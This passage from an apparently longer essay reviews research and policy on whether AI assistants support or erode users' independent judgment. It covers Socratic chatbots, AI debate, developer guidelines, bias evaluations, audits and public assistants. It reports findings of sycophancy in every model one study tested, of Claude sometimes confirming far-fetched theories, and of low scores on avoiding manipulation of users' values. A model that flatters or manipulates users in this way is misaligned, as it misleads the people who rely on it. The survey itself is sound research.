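In *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?*, Gousopoulos (2026) compared three groups of 90 school pupils, with an average age of 14 or 15, who were considering how a community should respond to climate change. One group worked with a chatbot that asked for evidence, pointed out whose interests they had overlooked and refused to make the decision for them. Another did the same investigation with printed questions, and the third had ordinary lessons. Reasoning improved most in the chatbot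 group and least in the group that had ordinary lessons. Within the chatbot group, pupils who more often checked the AI's claims against the sources improved more.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. Gousopoulos assigned whole classes to each method, so a good teacher or a keen class could account for some of the difference. Only the chatbot group was briefed on why a fluent answer isn't automatically correct. No group used an ordinary chatbot that gives answers, so the study can't show whether a chatbot that asks questions works better than one that answers them. He reports that no pupil relied too much on the AI, but that would have been hard to do because the AI didn't give answers.

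Some commercial assistants have modes that guide students with questions. Anthropic introduced a learning mode for Claude in April 2025, and OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT that July. A student who wants the answer can switch either mode off.

### Setting out the disagreement

On a contested question, an assistant can present the case for each side instead of a verdict. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which people answered questions with help from GPT-3.5, an older model. Some also saw model-written arguments for each of the two possible answers, and they were more accurate than the others when GPT-3.5's own guess was wrong. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. They also found no evidence that people working with the model were more accurate than the model alone.

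In a related method, two models debate a question and a person judges which answer is right. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about stories that the human judges couldn't read. The judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without a debate. But they had to read several rounds of argument to decide a single question, which is much more than most people will read for an answer about the news.

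Presenting two sides can also mislead when the evidence is lopsided. In experiments published in 2016, Derek Koehler showed people how many economists agreed or disagreed with a claim. When people also read a comment from each side, they had more trouble telling strong agreement from real division, even though they had the numbers. An assistant could have the same effect if it gave a fringe view and a well-supported one a paragraph each.

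### Designs that ask for effort and designs that save it

Forced questions, Socratic chatbots and two-sided answers all require work from the user, and an exhausted person has the least energy for it. She can get past the question by picking an option at random, or switch to a different assistant. Companies have reason to expect this. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance.

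Leaving may even be sensible. In the earlier example about the effort of checking, an assistant that forced the tired user to check would make her worse off, while one that halved the effort would give her a reason to check voluntarily.

Limited evidence favours making checks easier. *AI Watchdog* describes research in which some people saw an AI's full worked solution, while others saw part of it and had to complete the rest themselves. The partial solution helped people avoid wrong answers compared with no explanation, but the full solution helped more. People in the fact-checking study also used the in-window documents far more than people usually use links. Nobody has yet compared a forcing step with an easier check on the same task and recorded which product people keep using.

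More trials have tested hurried people than tired ones. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 people made estimates from pathology images with an AI's advice, and the weight they gave that advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 when they were short of time. *Offloading Score* (2026) calls the evidence that time pressure increases reliance on outside tools "robust", although the time limit in Shaw and Nave's puzzles did not clearly do so.

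Time pressure also changes which design works best. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on emergency medicine, describes a trial that compared showing AI advice before and after people made an initial decision. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first responded faster and were about as accurate, so the forcing step of making people commit to their own answer first slowed them down without any clear gain. In another trial the paper describes, people were more likely to drop their initial decision and accept the AI's recommendation when they had more time, so giving people more time doesn't always make them more independent.

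No published trial appears to have tested any of these designs on people who were tired, let alone those with epistemic exhaustion in Satta's sense. The closest evidence is the strain that students described to Miranda and colleagues, which a design that adds another check could worsen.

### What developers say they aim for

Two leading developers have published documents describing how they want their models to treat users' thinking. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should respect people's right to reach their own conclusions and help them be "smarter and saner". It also says Claude should be wary of promoting its own views, partly because Claude talks to so many people at once.

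The constitution accepts some kinds of dependence on AI. It compares relying on an AI to relying on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, which is healthy if the source is reliable and people would trust it less if it stopped being so. It also distinguishes reliance that a person would endorse on reflection from reliance that she would not. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. This standard is sensible but hard to apply to an exhausted user, who may want a verdict now and later regret having made a habit of asking for one.

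OpenAI's Model Spec, revised several times since 2024, says that the assistant should aim to "inform, not influence". It should have no agenda of its own, and when reliable sources disagree, it should describe the main views in proportion to their support. That rule would avoid the false balance in Koehler's experiments. The Model Spec also ranks responses from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. By this ranking, an assistant should abstain only when it is likely to be wrong.

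Some evidence exists on whether models behave this way, much of it from the companies that make them. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's replies showed signs of political bias. A month later, Anthropic scored Claude Opus 4.1 at 95 percent for even-handedness, close to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97. A Claude model graded the responses in Anthropic's test, and OpenAI and Anthropic each chose their own definition of bias.

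Independent results are less favorable. In 2025, Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues tested assistants on six kinds of support for users' agency, such as asking clarifying questions, encouraging learning and leaving important decisions to the user. Support was generally low to moderate. Anthropic's models, which predate the constitution, scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding manipulation of users' values. Conlon and Schwardmann also found sycophancy in every model they tested, which is hard to reconcile with the aim of informing people without influencing them.

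In a study published in January 2026, Anthropic researchers and their collaborators used a model to screen about 1.5 million real conversations with Claude for signs that Claude might be undermining users' judgment. They found a severe risk of distorting the user's picture of reality, for example by confirming a far-fetched theory, in roughly one conversation in 1,300. Even at that rate, a popular assistant would affect many people. Users tended to rate conversations with moderate or severe risks more favourably than others.

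These tests all examine models' responses, and none measures whether people who use a model for months think more independently than they otherwise would. Both companies describe that independence as their aim.

### Independent audits

Interface changes depend on a company's willingness to make them, so some proposals involve outsiders. Independent audits could catch slants that users can't see in their own conversations. But a company can tune its model to a known test, results go out of date with each new version, and auditors need some view of what a neutral answer is.

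Researchers already audit chatbots from the outside, as the Swedish study of political texts did, but they usually can't see hidden instructions or real conversations. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. The accompanying voluntary code of practice lists "harmful manipulation" as one such risk, and companies that sign it are generally expected to have outside experts carry out evaluations. But the code focuses on large-scale manipulation and wouldn't obviously cover an assistant that is a little one-sided or too agreeable.

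### Easy switching

A person who has used one assistant for a year may stay because it remembers her job, her health and her writing style. Letting her take that information elsewhere would make it easier to leave an assistant she no longer trusts. ChatGPT users can download their conversations, and European data protection law gives people a right to much of the data they have supplied. In 2026, Anthropic and Google added tools for importing memories from rival assistants.

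Easy switching has a drawback for the designs above, since it also helps users leave an assistant that makes them think or tells them they are wrong. If the new assistant receives a description of everything the user believes, it can agree with her from the first day.

### Publicly run assistants

A public assistant would have no advertisers to please and could publish its instructions and training data. Switzerland took a step towards this in September 2025, when the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a language model that anyone can use or build on. Its weights, training data and methods are open to inspection.

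The main objection is that a government that pays for an assistant may try to influence it, as governments have done with public broadcasters. Openness makes such influence harder to hide, but only if someone checks for it. The other problem is that Apertus was well behind the best commercial models when it came out, and people who want an answer with little effort have no particular reason to choose a weaker assistant just because it is public.

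### Support for independent sources

As clicks decline, reporting needs other sources of money. Governments can subsidise journalism or require technology companies to pay for it, and companies can buy access voluntarily. In January 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation announced that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Perplexity were among the paying customers for its data service. That month, Britain's competition regulator proposed that Google let publishers keep their work out of its AI summaries without disappearing from ordinary search results.

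Payments can make a newsroom dependent on the companies or politicians it reports on, and private deals tend to go to large publishers rather than local ones. Companies can also refuse to pay. After Canada passed a law in 2023 requiring the largest platforms to pay for news, Google agreed to contribute 100 million Canadian dollars a year, but Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada. An AI company facing a similar requirement could stop drawing on news sites in that country, and people who rely on its assistant would get answers based on less reporting.
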